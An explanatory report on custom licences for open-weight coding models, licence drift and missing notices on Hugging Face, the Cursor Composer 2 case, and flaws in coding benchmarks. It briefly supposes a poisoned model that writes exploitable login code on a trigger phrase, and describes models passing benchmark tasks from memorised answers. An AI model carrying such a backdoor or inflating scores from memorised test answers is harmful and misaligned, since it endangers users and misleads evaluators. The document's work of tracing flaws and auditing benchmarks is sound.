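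Muse Spark Open's licence has a much lower threshold than Llama 3.2's and, like K3's, is aimed at hosting companies. Riley (2026), in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*, reports that developers pay nothing to adapt the model or include it in their own software. A company needs a separate agreement with Meta if it sells the model as a hosted service and has had more than $20 million in gross revenue over 12 months. Products built on the model must carry the label "Built with Muse Spark Open", apparently whatever their size, while Moonshot requires a label only on very large products. Meta also bans some uses, including military ones.

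Lambert gives a different threshold of $20 million per month across a company's entire business, which would allow a company to earn up to $240 million a year without reaching it. Riley's figure is more plausible because it matches the hosting threshold Moonshot had introduced three months earlier. The $20 million monthly figure appears in Moonshot's display rule and would be easy to confuse with the hosting threshold. Meta's announcement mentions only "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free, so it doesn't settle which figure is right. A host with annual revenue between $20 million and $240 million should check the licence file before it starts selling access.

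According to Lambert, Meta's conditions also apply to the model's outputs and to derivative models. A developer who distils Muse Spark Open by training a small model on its answers might therefore have to put Meta's label on the small model, and a large host might need Meta's agreement to offer it.

Meta could find such a claim hard to enforce against anyone who never accepted its terms. Moonshot's hosting and display rules cover K3 and its "derivative works" but don't mention outputs, so the same developer would have a better argument that the rules don't apply to a model trained on K3's answers. However, the K3 licence doesn't define "derivative works".

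Meta released the much smaller Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0 rather than these terms. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2* attributes Meta's return to open weights partly to the rising cost of running AI and to businesses' wish to control their own models. Meta probably gave up little revenue by choosing permissive terms for Glimmer, because few companies would pay for a licence to host a 30-billion-parameter model when similar ones are free.

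### MiniMax M2.7 and the meaning of "commercial"

The licence for MiniMax M2.7 resembles MIT only for non-commercial use. Its opening lines, as reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB's *MiniMax Non-Commercial License 2026*, state that "commercial use requires prior written authorization". The rule has no revenue threshold, so a freelance programmer needs permission just as a cloud company does.

A lot then depends on what counts as commercial use. According to AI-Radar's *MiniMax M2.7*, MiniMax defines it broadly to include paid services, commercial APIs and the deployment of fine-tuned versions for profit. These examples all involve selling something that runs the model, but a company can also use a coding model to write software that it then sells without the model inside.

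In a discussion titled *license* on M2.7's Hugging Face page, a user asked whether someone who downloads the model and uses it to code a commercial application needs MiniMax's permission. The licence grants rights only for non-commercial purposes, and a programmer who is paid to write a commercial product has a commercial purpose in any ordinary sense. One could argue that permission isn't needed because the application contains no part of the model, but a company should get written permission first or choose another model. Apache 2.0 allows commercial use, so developers using a model under that licence don't need to ask.

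### A worked example

Suppose a firm that makes coding tools has $15 million in annual revenue and belongs to a corporate group with annual revenue of $200 million. No other company in the group sells access to AI models. The firm could give a model to its own programmers, use it to power a feature in its code editor, or sell access to it through an API. In all three cases, the firm would run the model on its own servers and keep the weights there.

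| Use | Apache 2.0 | Kimi K3 | Muse Spark Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal work | Nothing | No agreement or label | No fee |
| Feature in the code editor | Nothing | No agreement or label | "Built with" label, no fee |
| Paid access through an API | Nothing | Agreement with Moonshot | Label, and probably an agreement with Meta |

Meta's acceptable-use policy applies in all three cases.

The editor feature is free under the K3 licence because nobody in the group runs a hosting business. Users have some control over the model's inputs because they can type any instructions they like, but the licence doesn't count a product as hosting if it keeps the model within a feature or harness. The firm doesn't need a label either, because even if all its revenue came from the editor, that would be $1.25 million a month, far below the $20 million threshold.

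Once the firm sells API access, its customers choose their own prompts and settings, which makes this a Model as a Service business. Under the licence, the group's $200 million then counts along with the firm's $15 million. An independent firm of the same size could offer the same service without asking permission.

The API business would also affect the editor. Once a company meets the two conditions, it needs an agreement for *any* commercial use of K3, so a previously free feature would now require a contract. A sister company that uses K3 in an unrelated product would need one too, because its affiliate now hosts models. This would apply even if the firm's API offered only an Apache-licensed model. A group this size should therefore find out who is using K3 before any of its companies starts selling model access.

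Whether the firm needs an agreement to use Muse Spark Open depends on the disputed threshold and on whose revenue Meta counts. The Llama 3.2 licence counted affiliates. If the new one does too, the firm needs an agreement under Riley's 12-month threshold, because the group's $200 million in annual revenue is ten times that figure. Under Lambert's monthly threshold it probably doesn't, because the group averages $16.7 million a month. If Meta counts only the firm's own revenue, the firm is below both thresholds.

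The firm could avoid hosting K3 by relaying its customers' requests to a Moonshot-certified partner, but it would then have to accept the partner's terms, which can be stricter than the licence on the weights. Databricks, a data and AI company that sells access to Kimi models, bars customers from using the models or their output to build or improve any product that competes with them. The K3 licence has no such ban. Before signing, a coding-tool firm would want to know whether its own assistant counts as a competing product.

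### Why developers add these conditions

Training a model as large as K3 is very expensive, and a permissive licence lets other companies sell access to it without contributing to that cost. Hosts and the developer both pay for computers, electricity and staff to serve the model, but the developer also has to recover the cost of training, so a host can undercut it and still make a profit.

According to Interconnected, Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed and attracted so little interest that the company published the weights of later generations. Hardly anyone in the United States had heard of Moonshot until programmers found that its open models were cheap and good at coding. By K3, the company had so many users that it had to pause new sign-ups because it lacked computing capacity. Some customers also refuse to send private data to a Chinese company's servers. Other hosts can reach those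 customers and have the machines to serve them, so Moonshot benefits when these hosts run its models, as long as it gets a share of the revenue.

Alibaba has instead kept the most advanced version of Qwen exclusive to its own cloud. This protects its revenue but limits the model to people willing to use that cloud.

The K3 condition gives Moonshot a way to negotiate revenue sharing. Interconnected expected such deals and wrote that Moonshot was already getting agreements from US companies. Lambert likewise writes that recent licences include revenue thresholds so that developers can set up revenue-sharing agreements with companies that resell their models. Neither source gives the percentage of revenue to be shared.

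On the day Moonshot released the weights, Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, found seven providers offering the model on OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. At those prices, a customer who sends a billion tokens of code and receives 100 million in return pays $4,500. Under a permissive licence, a host would keep all of it. If Moonshot had negotiated a share of, say, 20%, it would receive $900.

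The matching prices are consistent with hosts having to pay Moonshot, which would leave them less room to undercut it. But the prices could also match because hosts often copy the developer's price at launch and a model this large is expensive for anyone to run. If revenue sharing keeps prices up, developers who use K3 through a host are paying for part of its training, even though the licence places no direct obligations on them.

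A condition on hosts is also easier to enforce than one on ordinary users. Hosts advertise the models they sell, so Moonshot can find unlicensed hosts by checking their websites, but it can't see what a company does on a private server. Moonshot's legal position is less secure, because copyright may not cover weights. Large hosts still have practical reasons to sign, since they want to offer new models on launch day and usually need the files and technical help in advance. Meta had API platforms ready when it announced Muse Spark Open, and it called five of them "Hosted Inference Partners" in the announcement.

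### Why critics object

Critics mostly complain that the added terms are unclear. In *A new kind of badgeware license?*, posted to an Open Source Initiative mailing list soon after Kimi K2 came out, Duan (2025) raised several questions about the one paragraph added to the model's licence. ("Badgeware" is software whose licence requires users to display a name or logo.) The paragraph applied when K2 "is used for" a product, and Duan asked whether that would include using K2 to clean a dataset and then training a different model on the result. The licence also left open what counted as a derivative work, and how to count monthly users when anyone may sublicense the model.

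Moonshot dealt with some of this in the K3 licence, which defines Model as a Service and internal use. The licence keeps the phrase "is used for" in the display rule and still doesn't define derivative works or monthly active users. The new hosting rule also uses undefined terms, such as "affiliates". Companies usually count as affiliates when one controls the other or both have the same owner, but contracts differ on how much ownership amounts to control. If an investment fund owned 40% of both a cloud company and a coding start-up, it could be unclear whether they were affiliates.

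People who follow these licences closely have misread or disagreed about them. Riley and Lambert report different thresholds for Muse Spark Open. In a Hugging Face thread titled *I was here!!!*, a user complained that the K3 licence "bans any company from serving this model" if its income is above a certain level, when the licence requires those companies to make a deal. A developer can lose users who would have been within the terms because of mistakes like these.

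Non-standard terms also create work. A company's lawyers can review Apache 2.0 once and approve it for every model that carries it. They have to review each custom licence separately, ask how each product will use the model, and do both again when a new version comes with new terms. The company then has to monitor its revenue and user numbers in case it crosses a threshold. Even companies that turn out to owe nothing have to read the licence to find that out. Duan says the trend towards modified open-source licences is creating "a quagmire of legal noncompliance".

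The strength of this objection depends on the company. The K3 licence is about a page long, shorter than Apache 2.0, so a start-up that will never host models or come near $20 million in revenue can read it in five minutes and be reasonably sure that it is unaffected. A multinational with dozens of subsidiaries may struggle to find out whether any of them gives outsiders access to a model. Hosts clearly need an agreement, so their uncertainty is mostly about price. An agreement with a Chinese developer also exposes a US host to government restrictions on foreign transactions.

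Willison calls the K2 licence "janky" but credits Moonshot for always describing K3 as open weight, never as open source. A developer who sees "open source" may reasonably assume the licence has no added conditions and skip reading it.

### Do the terms affect adoption?

Lambert thinks licences "haven't been the determining factor of AI adoption" so far. Lambert expects many people to build on Muse Spark Open through inference providers, many companies to ignore its terms, and Meta to pursue only egregious violations. This view has some support, since Lambert reports that almost nobody complied with Meta's branding rule for Llama or Moonshot's for Kimi.

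The same article says the licence is the thing most likely to hold Muse Spark Open back, and calls complex custom terms an unnecessary risk for developers who want to regain users. Both views can be true, because a licence that most people ignore can still put off those who take it seriously. These are likely to be large companies with legal departments, which are also the customers most able to pay. Widespread non-compliance also makes adoption figures hard to interpret, since a million downloads might mean that developers find the terms acceptable or that they never read them.

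Usage data show that models with custom terms can still become popular. Three of the eight open-weight models in Mozilla's OpenRouter top ten had licences that the Open Source Initiative has not approved.

OpenRouter's usage figures, however, are poor evidence of whether licence conditions deter developers. Its customers buy access by the token, and the inference provider deals with the model developer's hosting terms. A programmer on OpenRouter can switch from an Apache-licensed model to K3 by changing a model name in a settings file, and may never see a licence. The terms matter more to a company that wants to download the weights, fine-tune them and build a product on the result, but OpenRouter's figures don't include models that companies run on their own machines.

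Popularity also depends on how good the models are. Developers tend to reserve custom terms for their largest models, as Alibaba and Meta did in 2026, so the models with the most conditions are often the most capable. In Meta's own comparison, which Riley reports, Kimi K3 scored 85 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line coding, and Muse Spark Open scored 76.4. Many people may dislike K3's terms but use it anyway because it performs better. The developer's nationality matters too. Lambert finds that Western open-weight models attract far more users than Chinese ones of similar size and performance, so a simple comparison of Muse's and Kimi's popularity couldn't separate that preference from any effect of their licences.

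In Mozilla's developer survey, projects using open models reached production, meaning use in a live product, at a lower rate than those using closed models. Licence restrictions alone can't explain the difference, because closed models, whose users never get the weights, have the most restrictive terms of all. A company that runs an open model itself has to find the hardware, keep the service running and arrange its own security, even if the model is under Apache 2.0. With a closed model, it pays the model's developer to do all of that.

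The survey also asked developers what blocked them, but their answers can't measure the effect of a particular licence. Someone who names licensing as a blocker could be worried about a revenue threshold, code the model copied from its training data, or a missing licence file. Developers may also not know about the decisions that matter most. If a company's lawyers leave a model off the approved list, its programmers never try it and have no failed project to report. Those already using a model will tend to mention later problems, such as cost or reliability, rather than a licence they accepted at the start.

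A better test would compare the same model under two licences. Arcee AI's Trinity models changed licence, but both licences were permissive, so companies had little reason to treat the models differently afterwards. Moonshot made its terms much stricter between K2 and K3, but K3 was also a far stronger model, so either difference could explain a change in use. The clearest evidence would come from a developer that moved an existing model from custom terms to Apache 2.0 and changed nothing else. Researchers could then see whether more hosts offered the model and more people published fine-tuned versions.

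## What happens to licence terms when models are modified and passed on?

When someone modifies a model and publishes the result, the original terms usually still apply, but the modified model's page often doesn't mention them. Large studies of Hugging Face and GitHub have found that uploaders replace restrictive licences with permissive ones, and that most models labelled with a permissive licence don't include its text. Because the studies count labels and files, they are good evidence of poor record-keeping but weaker evidence of licence violations. Poor records are also a safety problem, because required licence notices help people trace where a model came from.

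### Licence drift between models

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses metadata to build family trees of the 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face. Uploaders can name the model they started from and state whether they fine-tuned it, compressed it, merged it with another or trained an adapter for it. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 declared descendants over several generations. The study didn't compare weights, so a derivative looks unrelated to the original model if its uploader didn't name that model.

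The researchers counted 320,065 cases of a child model inheriting from a parent, and in 14.98% of them, or about 48,000, the two had different licences. The changes tended to run in one direction. The researchers ranked the 20 most common licences so that as many changes as possible went from a higher-ranked licence to a lower-ranked one, and the best ranking fitted 84% of the changes. If changes were random, no ranking would fit much more than half. Google's Gemma licence came first, Llama licences took four of the next seven places, and Apache 2.0 came thirteenth. Uploaders who dropped the Gemma licence most often chose Apache 2.0 or MIT.

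The ranking doesn't run neatly from strict to lenient. MIT ranks above Apache 2.0, with the Llama 3.3 licence between them, and the GPL is near the end even though it puts far more conditions on redistribution than MIT or Apache 2.0.

Some of these changes are lawful. Apache 2.0 lets people publish a derivative model under other terms, so moving from Apache to the GPL can be lawful. The Gemma licence in the study, by contrast, required anyone who shared a derivative to pass on a copy of the agreement, which also restricted certain uses. Someone who uploads a fine-tuned Gemma model with only an Apache tag is offering permissions that only Google could give.

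The 14.98% figure includes licence changes in every direction, so it is not a violation rate. The study would also count a change if an uploader chose Apache 2.0 for their own adapter and explained Google's terms in the model card, because a Hugging Face model has a single licence tag. It misses licence drift in models with no declared parent. k-l-lambda's *Kimi-K2.5-MTP* is a small example. The name suggests a component for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which has a modified MIT licence, but its 24-byte model card contains only a standard MIT tag.

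### From models to applications

*From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) tracks licences from models to the software that uses them. The researchers took models with more than 20 likes on Hugging Face and searched GitHub for Python files containing the models' names. They then checked the code against 11,000 patterns to confirm that it loaded the model rather than just mentioning it in a comment. This left 136,375 repositories that used 6,999 models. The researchers identified the licences in each repository with a scanner called ScanCode and compared the licence categories with those of the models.

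| Category of the model's licence | Applications with a licence in the same category |
|---|---|
| Permissive | 91.9% |
| Copyleft, such as the GPL | 25.3% |
| Non-commercial | 6.7% |
| Share-alike (weaker copyleft) | 1.7% |
| Machine-learning licences with use terms | 0.4% |

Of all the licences ScanCode found in the repositories, 90.6% were permissive, so an application would have about the same chance of a permissive licence if its programmer had never looked at the model's terms. The results therefore don't show that permissive terms are passed on while other terms are lost. Copyleft is the only category with a sizeable difference, at 25.3% for applications that use copyleft models against 6.3% of all repository licences. Some programmers who use copyleft models probably choose copyleft deliberately, or already preferred it.

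The study counts a violation when the two licences conflict in a compatibility matrix, a table of which licences can be combined. The researchers started from an existing matrix for open-source software, added Creative Commons' official rules, and wrote their own rules for machine-learning licences after reading the terms. By this test, 35.5% of links between models and applications (128,568 of 362,424) were violations. The European Commission's matrix, which doesn't account for use restrictions in machine-learning licences, gave 3.2%, and a matrix from an earlier academic study gave 1.1%.

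Most of the difference comes from applications with permissive licences that used models with machine-learning licences. These made up 84.9% of the violations, and without them the rate would be about 5%. The 35.5% figure therefore depends on whether, for example, an MIT-licensed application conflicts with a Llama-licensed model.

Releasing an application under a more permissive licence than the model it uses often doesn't break the model's licence. For example, a programmer might publish a short program under MIT that downloads a Llama model from Hugging Face when it starts. The MIT licence covers the program, and the user receives the model from Hugging Face under Meta's terms. Jewitt and colleagues write that machine-learning licences commonly require an application to include the original terms even if its own code has a different licence, so one repository can contain both licences.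 A programmer would be more likely to break the licence by copying the weights into the repository without Meta's terms, or by ignoring a rule about displaying the model's name. Comparing licence categories can't detect either violation.

The study is better evidence that applications rarely disclose a model's terms to users. Of the more than 513,000 licences ScanCode recorded in the repositories, only 995 were machine-learning licences. Someone who read an application's licence file would usually not learn about the use restrictions on the model inside.

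### Labels without licence texts

Permissive licences should be easy to comply with, since they require little more than including a copy of the licence and the existing notices. But a 2026 audit by Jewitt and colleagues found licence text missing from 95.8% of permissively labelled models. They traced 124,278 supply chains, each running from a training dataset to a model to a GitHub application, and tested the labels in the 28,724 chains where all three parts were under MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD-3-Clause, another permissive licence. Only 132 of the 4,077 models in those chains (3.2%) had both the full licence text and a copyright notice, compared with 74.2% of the applications.

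GitHub projects conventionally keep a LICENSE file at the top of the repository. On Hugging Face, a developer enters a licence in the model card's metadata and the site displays it as a tag, so the page looks complete without the file. Large organisations do no better than hobbyists at including the licence documents. Of the 462 models and datasets in the audit from 15 of the most-followed organisations on Hugging Face, seven had both the licence text and a notice. One Apache-labelled model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had no licence text, although 907 applications in the sample relied on it.

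The researchers searched only files with likely names, such as LICENSE or README, but this doesn't explain the result. When they scanned every file in 364 model repositories, they found only eight where the narrower search had missed all the licence information.

They then checked whether applications kept the notices of the few models that met all the requirements. They searched each application for the copyright notice of the model it used, ignoring punctuation and capitalisation, and found it in 121 of 2,104 cases, or 5.75%.

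The other 94% did not necessarily break the licence, because MIT and Apache 2.0 require notices only from people who pass on copies. The audit identified applications by code that loads a model, whether or not the repository contained the weights, and a program that fetches the model from Hugging Face doesn't pass on a copy. The 5.75% figure mainly shows that people can't rely on an application's files to find out which model it uses.

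### Does a label give permission by itself?

Jewitt and colleagues argue that reuse may fall outside the licence when the licence text is missing, and Apache 2.0's wording gives this some support. The licence defines the licensed work as one made available under the licence "as indicated by a copyright notice" in or attached to the work, and only 4.8% of the permissively labelled models had a copyright notice.

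A developer's public label may itself imply permission. The tag "apache-2.0" identifies one published text, and a developer who chooses it and invites the public to download the files can hardly claim later to have given no permission. Programmers also routinely license work by reference. For example, the short header that the Apache Software Foundation recommends for source files links to the licence instead of reproducing it. Chae and colleagues describe open-source licences as unilateral public grants, which need no agreement from the user, so it shouldn't matter whether the user saw the full text. If weights aren't copyrightable, the developer may also have no copyright to enforce.

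The reply seems stronger for someone who downloads a model from its original developer and runs it. It would be strange for a court to punish people who relied on the developer's own label just because the developer forgot to upload a file.

If a model is labelled with a licence but comes without the licence text, someone who redistributes it is in a weaker position than someone who only uses it. The redistributor can mostly solve the problem by adding the standard text, and can't be expected to preserve notices that never existed. This is slightly harder with the MIT licence, because its text begins with a blank for the year and the copyright owner's name, and a distributor who has only the label must guess whom to credit.

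Implied permission does not resolve licence drift, because only the owner's conduct can imply the owner's consent. If a hobbyist fine-tunes a Gemma model and tags the result MIT, the tag can license the hobbyist's changes but not Google's original model. Someone who downloads the result sees the same tag as on a model whose sole developer chose MIT, and would have to trace the model's history through each of its parent models to tell the difference.

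### Cursor's Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

In March 2026 Cursor, an American company that makes an AI code editor, launched a coding model called Composer 2. According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, the announcement presented the model as Cursor's own achievement without mentioning that it was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Within hours a developer known as Fynn sent the editor's traffic through a debugging proxy, a program that records requests, and found a model name that included "kimi-k2p5-rl". The last two letters stand for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.

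Moonshot had released K2.5 that January under a modified MIT licence, according to the European Open Source AI Index's *Kimi K2.5* entry. Like Kimi K2's licence, it requires products earning more than $20 million a month to show the model's name even if they use a derivative, so Cursor's further training didn't remove the obligation. Cursor had announced in November 2025 that its annualised revenue was above $1 billion, or more than $80 million a month. In the Cursor forum thread *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, a user quoted the display rule and asked why Cursor hadn't followed it.

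Cursor confirmed the connection the same week. Lee Robinson, its vice president of developer education, wrote in a post reproduced by Dataconomy that about a quarter of the computing used for the final model came from the base model and that Cursor was following the licence. Co-founder Aman Sanger called it "a miss" not to have mentioned Kimi. Moonshot then publicly congratulated Cursor and described Cursor's access to K2.5 through the hosting company Fireworks as "part of an authorized commercial partnership" (statement quoted in full in Willison, 2026).

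That partnership probably settles the licensing question. A copyright owner can offer the public one set of terms and agree different ones with a particular company. Cursor, Fireworks and Moonshot haven't published their contracts, so outsiders can't check whether the contracts waived the display rule. VentureBeat wrote that Cursor may not originally have met that rule, but Moonshot was the party with a right to complain, and it approved of the arrangement. The Kimi K3 licence, which Moonshot published four months later, explicitly exempts companies that use a certified hosting partner from displaying the name.

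Cursor disclosed more after the dispute. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names K2.5 as the base and says Cursor compared candidates on coding knowledge, ability to track a program's state and how well they predicted the company's own code, while also considering how efficiently each would run. Cursor then trained K2.5 on a large collection of mostly code, followed by reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, thanks the Kimi team and Fireworks. These documents wouldn't satisfy a rule about the user interface, so if the public licence did apply, Cursor would still have needed a label in its editor. Cursor also used K2.5 for its next model, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

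A standard MIT or Apache licence would have required even less of Cursor. Composer 2 runs on servers and customers never receive the weights, so the conditions on distributing copies wouldn't apply. Cursor could have kept the base model secret indefinitely without breaking either licence. The only legal requirement to show the base model's name on the product came from the paragraph Moonshot had added.

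### What model cards leave out

People who modify a model need to know how it was made as well as what they may do with it. Chae and colleagues also analysed the model cards of the 500 popular models in their licence count. Of these models, 61.4% had permissive licences. Nearly all had a card, and about three-quarters had fields on safety. More popular models were not better documented. These results come partly from counting keywords, which can show that a card mentions a risk but not whether the information is useful.

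The paper identifies two main gaps:

- **Heritage.** Cards rarely explain in a standard way which other models influenced this one, for example by generating its training data, grading its answers or serving as the teacher in distillation.
- **Safety behaviour.** Many cards warn that a model may produce harmful content without saying how the developer tested it, what went wrong, or which kinds of prompt made its safeguards fail.

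Suppose a company fine-tunes a coding model to review security patches, and the new version starts complying with requests for malware. If the original model card described the developer's safety tests, the company could repeat them on both versions and see what its training had changed. It couldn't do this if the card gave only a general warning. A model's origins matter too, because a model trained on another model's answers may have picked up that model's mistakes or patterns of refusal, and a developer who doesn't know about the connection won't think to check for them.

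Documentation also gets shorter as models are passed on. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent's model card is on average about twice as long as its child's, and that about 30% of derivative models have cards that appear to be automatically generated. A short card can be enough if it links to a good parent card, but the parent card can't describe what the later developer changed.

Chae and colleagues propose a standard template covering a model's heritage, safety training and known failures. They also suggest revising Apache 2.0 so that the model card replaces the copyright notice, which would make people who share a model responsible for passing on its documentation. Developers would have a clearer duty, but many already ignore the much simpler one of including a licence file. A site that hosts models would probably achieve more by refusing uploads with missing fields.

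### Tracing a flaw to derivative models

Licence notices identify whose work a model contains, so removing them often removes the evidence of the model's origin. That evidence matters when a base model turns out to have a flaw.

If researchers discovered that a popular coding model had been trained on poisoned data and wrote an exploitable login function whenever a prompt contained a certain phrase, fine-tuning might not remove that behaviour. The original developer would have no list of the companies that had built on its model, so each company would have to work out for itself whether it was affected. Many ordinary software projects have a machine-readable list of the packages they use that a security team can search, but for a model the team depends on whatever the uploader chose to declare.

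Uploaders often don't declare what their models were built from. In their 2026 audit, Jewitt and colleagues found that 29.6% of 1.92 million models named a base model and 7.1% named a training dataset. Some of the others were trained from scratch and have no base model to name, so the real gap is smaller than it looks. But when one model doesn't name its base, every model derived from it can lose its recorded link to the original, and Laufer and colleagues found some families nearly 40 generations deep.

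*Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to fill in missing model metadata automatically. In its sample of 317,133 language models, uploaders had left more than half of the licence fields empty, and more than half of the fields for how a model was derived from its parent. The researchers used each model's configuration file, which the usual software needs to build the model before loading its weights. Modifications leave traces in this file. For example, compressed models gain quantisation settings, and models adapted to a narrow task often lose general text-generation settings.

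The researchers trained classifiers to predict the missing fields from the names of these settings and the model's tags. The predictions increased the number of licence chains they could trace from 60,965 to 131,356. The share of licence patterns with an incompatibility rose only slightly, from 34.8% to 36.8%, so the newly traced chains seem to have similar problems to the others.

A predicted licence doesn't give anyone permission to use a model, because it is a guess about what the uploader would have entered. Predictions are more useful for tracing flaws, where a good guess can help a security team choose which models to test first. However, the five fields the method predicts don't include the parent model's name. Investigators can sometimes identify an undeclared parent by comparing weights, since light fine-tuning leaves a model's weights close to the original's.

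Neither method works on a model that customers can reach only through a company's service. If someone had found a flaw in Kimi K2.5 on the day Composer 2 came out, Cursor's customers would have had no reason to think it affected them. They learned that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5 because Fynn could intercept the editor's requests, which Cursor soon prevented. Even if they had known this from the start, they would still have had to test Composer 2 for the flaw, because Cursor's own extensive training might have removed it.

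Ajibode and colleagues want websites such as Hugging Face to produce an "AI bill of materials" for each upload, a machine-readable record of the model's origin and licence. This would help companies that download models, but customers of a hosted product would benefit only if the company running it also published a record, which neither Apache 2.0 nor MIT requires.

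## What does a coding benchmark score measure, and what can distort it?

A coding benchmark score measures how often a model passed one set of tests in a particular harness, with limited time and computing power. Changing the harness or the limits can move a score by far more than the leads developers advertise over rival models, and audits have found faults in many of the tests. These distortions affect more than marketing, because OpenAI also uses the results to inform its decisions about deployment and safety, according to its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

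### One task from start to finish

SWE-bench is a collection of real bug reports and feature requests from GitHub that programmers have already resolved. One task, django-11099, comes from Django, a Python framework for building websites. The bug is that Django accepts usernames that end with a line break.

The model gets the text of the report and a copy of Django's code from just before the fix. Working through a harness, it searches the code and finds the pattern that defines a valid username. The pattern ends in `$`, which in Python matches at the end of a text and also just before a final line break. Replacing it with `\Z`, which matches only at the end, fixes the bug. The pattern appears in two places, one for basic Latin letters and one for all alphabets, so a complete fix changes two lines. The harness saves the changes as a patch, a file that lists the lines removed and added.

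The testing software then applies the patch and runs two groups of tests that the model hasn't seen. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. For example, one might submit a username with a line break at the end and check that Django rejects it. Tests in the second group passed on the old code and should still pass, which checks that the patch hasn't broken something else. The task counts as resolved if every test passes, even if the code is badly written, and otherwise the patch gets no credit.

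*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) draws its tasks from about 90,000 proposed code changes to 12 Python projects. It includes only changes that maintainers had accepted, that resolved an issue, and that came with at least one test that failed before the change and passed after it. This left 2,294 tasks, and a model's score is the percentage it resolves. Claude 2, the best model tested in the paper, resolved 1.96%. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks and kept 500 that seemed clear and fair. Scores on this subset, SWE-bench Verified, became standard in announcements of new models.

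### How the newer benchmarks differ

| Benchmark | What the agent has to do | What the score counts |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Resolve an issue in one of 12 Python projects | Share of 500 tasks where all tests pass |
| SWE-bench Pro (public set) | Make a larger change to one of 11 projects | Share of 731 tasks where all tests pass |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Complete a job on a command line | Share of 89 tasks where the result passes its tests |
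| FrontierCode 2.0 | Make a change that a project's maintainer would accept | Weighted mark, with zero for any disqualifying fault |

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) has harder tasks than SWE-bench. The average reference solution changes 107 lines in four files, compared with 33 lines in fewer than two files. The researchers also added requirements to the task descriptions, including any function names the tests expect. Without these additions, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, which they attribute to tests rejecting valid solutions. The benchmark has 731 public tasks, 858 that the researchers keep secret and 276 from start-ups' private code.

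All of the public tasks come from projects under the GPL or similar copyleft licences. The researchers expected developers to leave such code out of commercial training data for legal reasons, which protects the benchmark only to the extent that developers do so.

Terminal-Bench tasks range from training a model to administering a server, and the agent succeeds if it leaves the machine in the required state. Version 2.1 corrected 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Terminal-Bench (2026) explained that some tasks relied on outside software that had since changed, some allowed too little time or memory, and one required a PostgreSQL query but tested for a different database language. The benchmark has since reached version 4.0. Its maintainers now raise the main version number whenever a change requires everyone to rerun their models, so scores from 2.1 and 4.0 aren't comparable.

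FrontierCode comes from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote the tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each. They grade a change on its design and thoroughness as well as on whether it works. For example, if the prompt describes a bug that also exists in a neighbouring piece of code, the agent should fix both. A change that fails any "blocking" criterion scores zero.

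Kimi K3's score fell from 44.2% on version 1.1 to 17.7% on version 2.0, while Claude Opus 5.5's fell from 54.6% to 45.5%. The gap between them grew from 10 points to 28, so any estimate of how far open-weight models lag depends heavily on the benchmark. Cognition has a commercial interest in these results, but its own SWE-2 model had one of the largest falls, from 50.0% to 23.9%.

### Contamination and faulty tests

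OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the tests rejected many correct solutions and that models had seen some of the tasks and answers during training.

OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Many tests required a detail that the task description didn't mention. In a task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called get_annotation, so a correct solution fails if it doesn't use that name. Other tests checked for extra features. The description of a task from SymPy, a mathematics library, covers one bug, but the tests cover three because the original programmer had fixed all three together.

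The 59.4% figure applies only to the tasks OpenAI picked, which were ones that models found hard. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If no model could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. Faulty tests could therefore account for most of the remaining failures.

A contaminated model can pass even a faulty test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called edit_only that the task description didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning included details it remembered from Django's release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per task to test what they remembered. All three reproduced details of some tasks. Given only the identifier django-11099, Gemini produced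 the bug report and the exact two-line fix with its line numbers, so it could have passed that task without reading any of Django's code.

This shows that the models had been trained on answers, but not how many points that added to their scores. GPT-5 had the solutions and could keep adjusting its questions, so it may have elicited memorised answers that the models wouldn't produce in an ordinary test. All three models are closed, but open-weight models are trained on much of the same public code. Publishing a model's weights doesn't solve the problem, because outsiders still can't search its training data.

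Developers can reduce the risk themselves. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, excluded the projects used in SWE-bench and SWE-bench Pro from the practice environments for its Apache-licensed coding model, North Mini Code, according to its *Introducing North Mini Code* (2026). This kept those projects out of the practice tasks used late in training, but it wouldn't remove them from the general code and web pages used earlier.

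OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing it as well. AI agents working under human supervision judged 200 of the 731 public tasks broken, and a separate team of engineers judged 249 broken. Some tasks had tests so weak that incomplete fixes passed, so faults can raise scores as well as lower them.

The best score on the public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that scores 80.3% passes about 587 tasks, but the agents' review found only 531 unbroken, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Weak tests explain only about 30 of these. In the others, the model met requirements that the task description left out or got wrong. It may have worked them out from the surrounding code or remembered them from training.

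### Harness and budget

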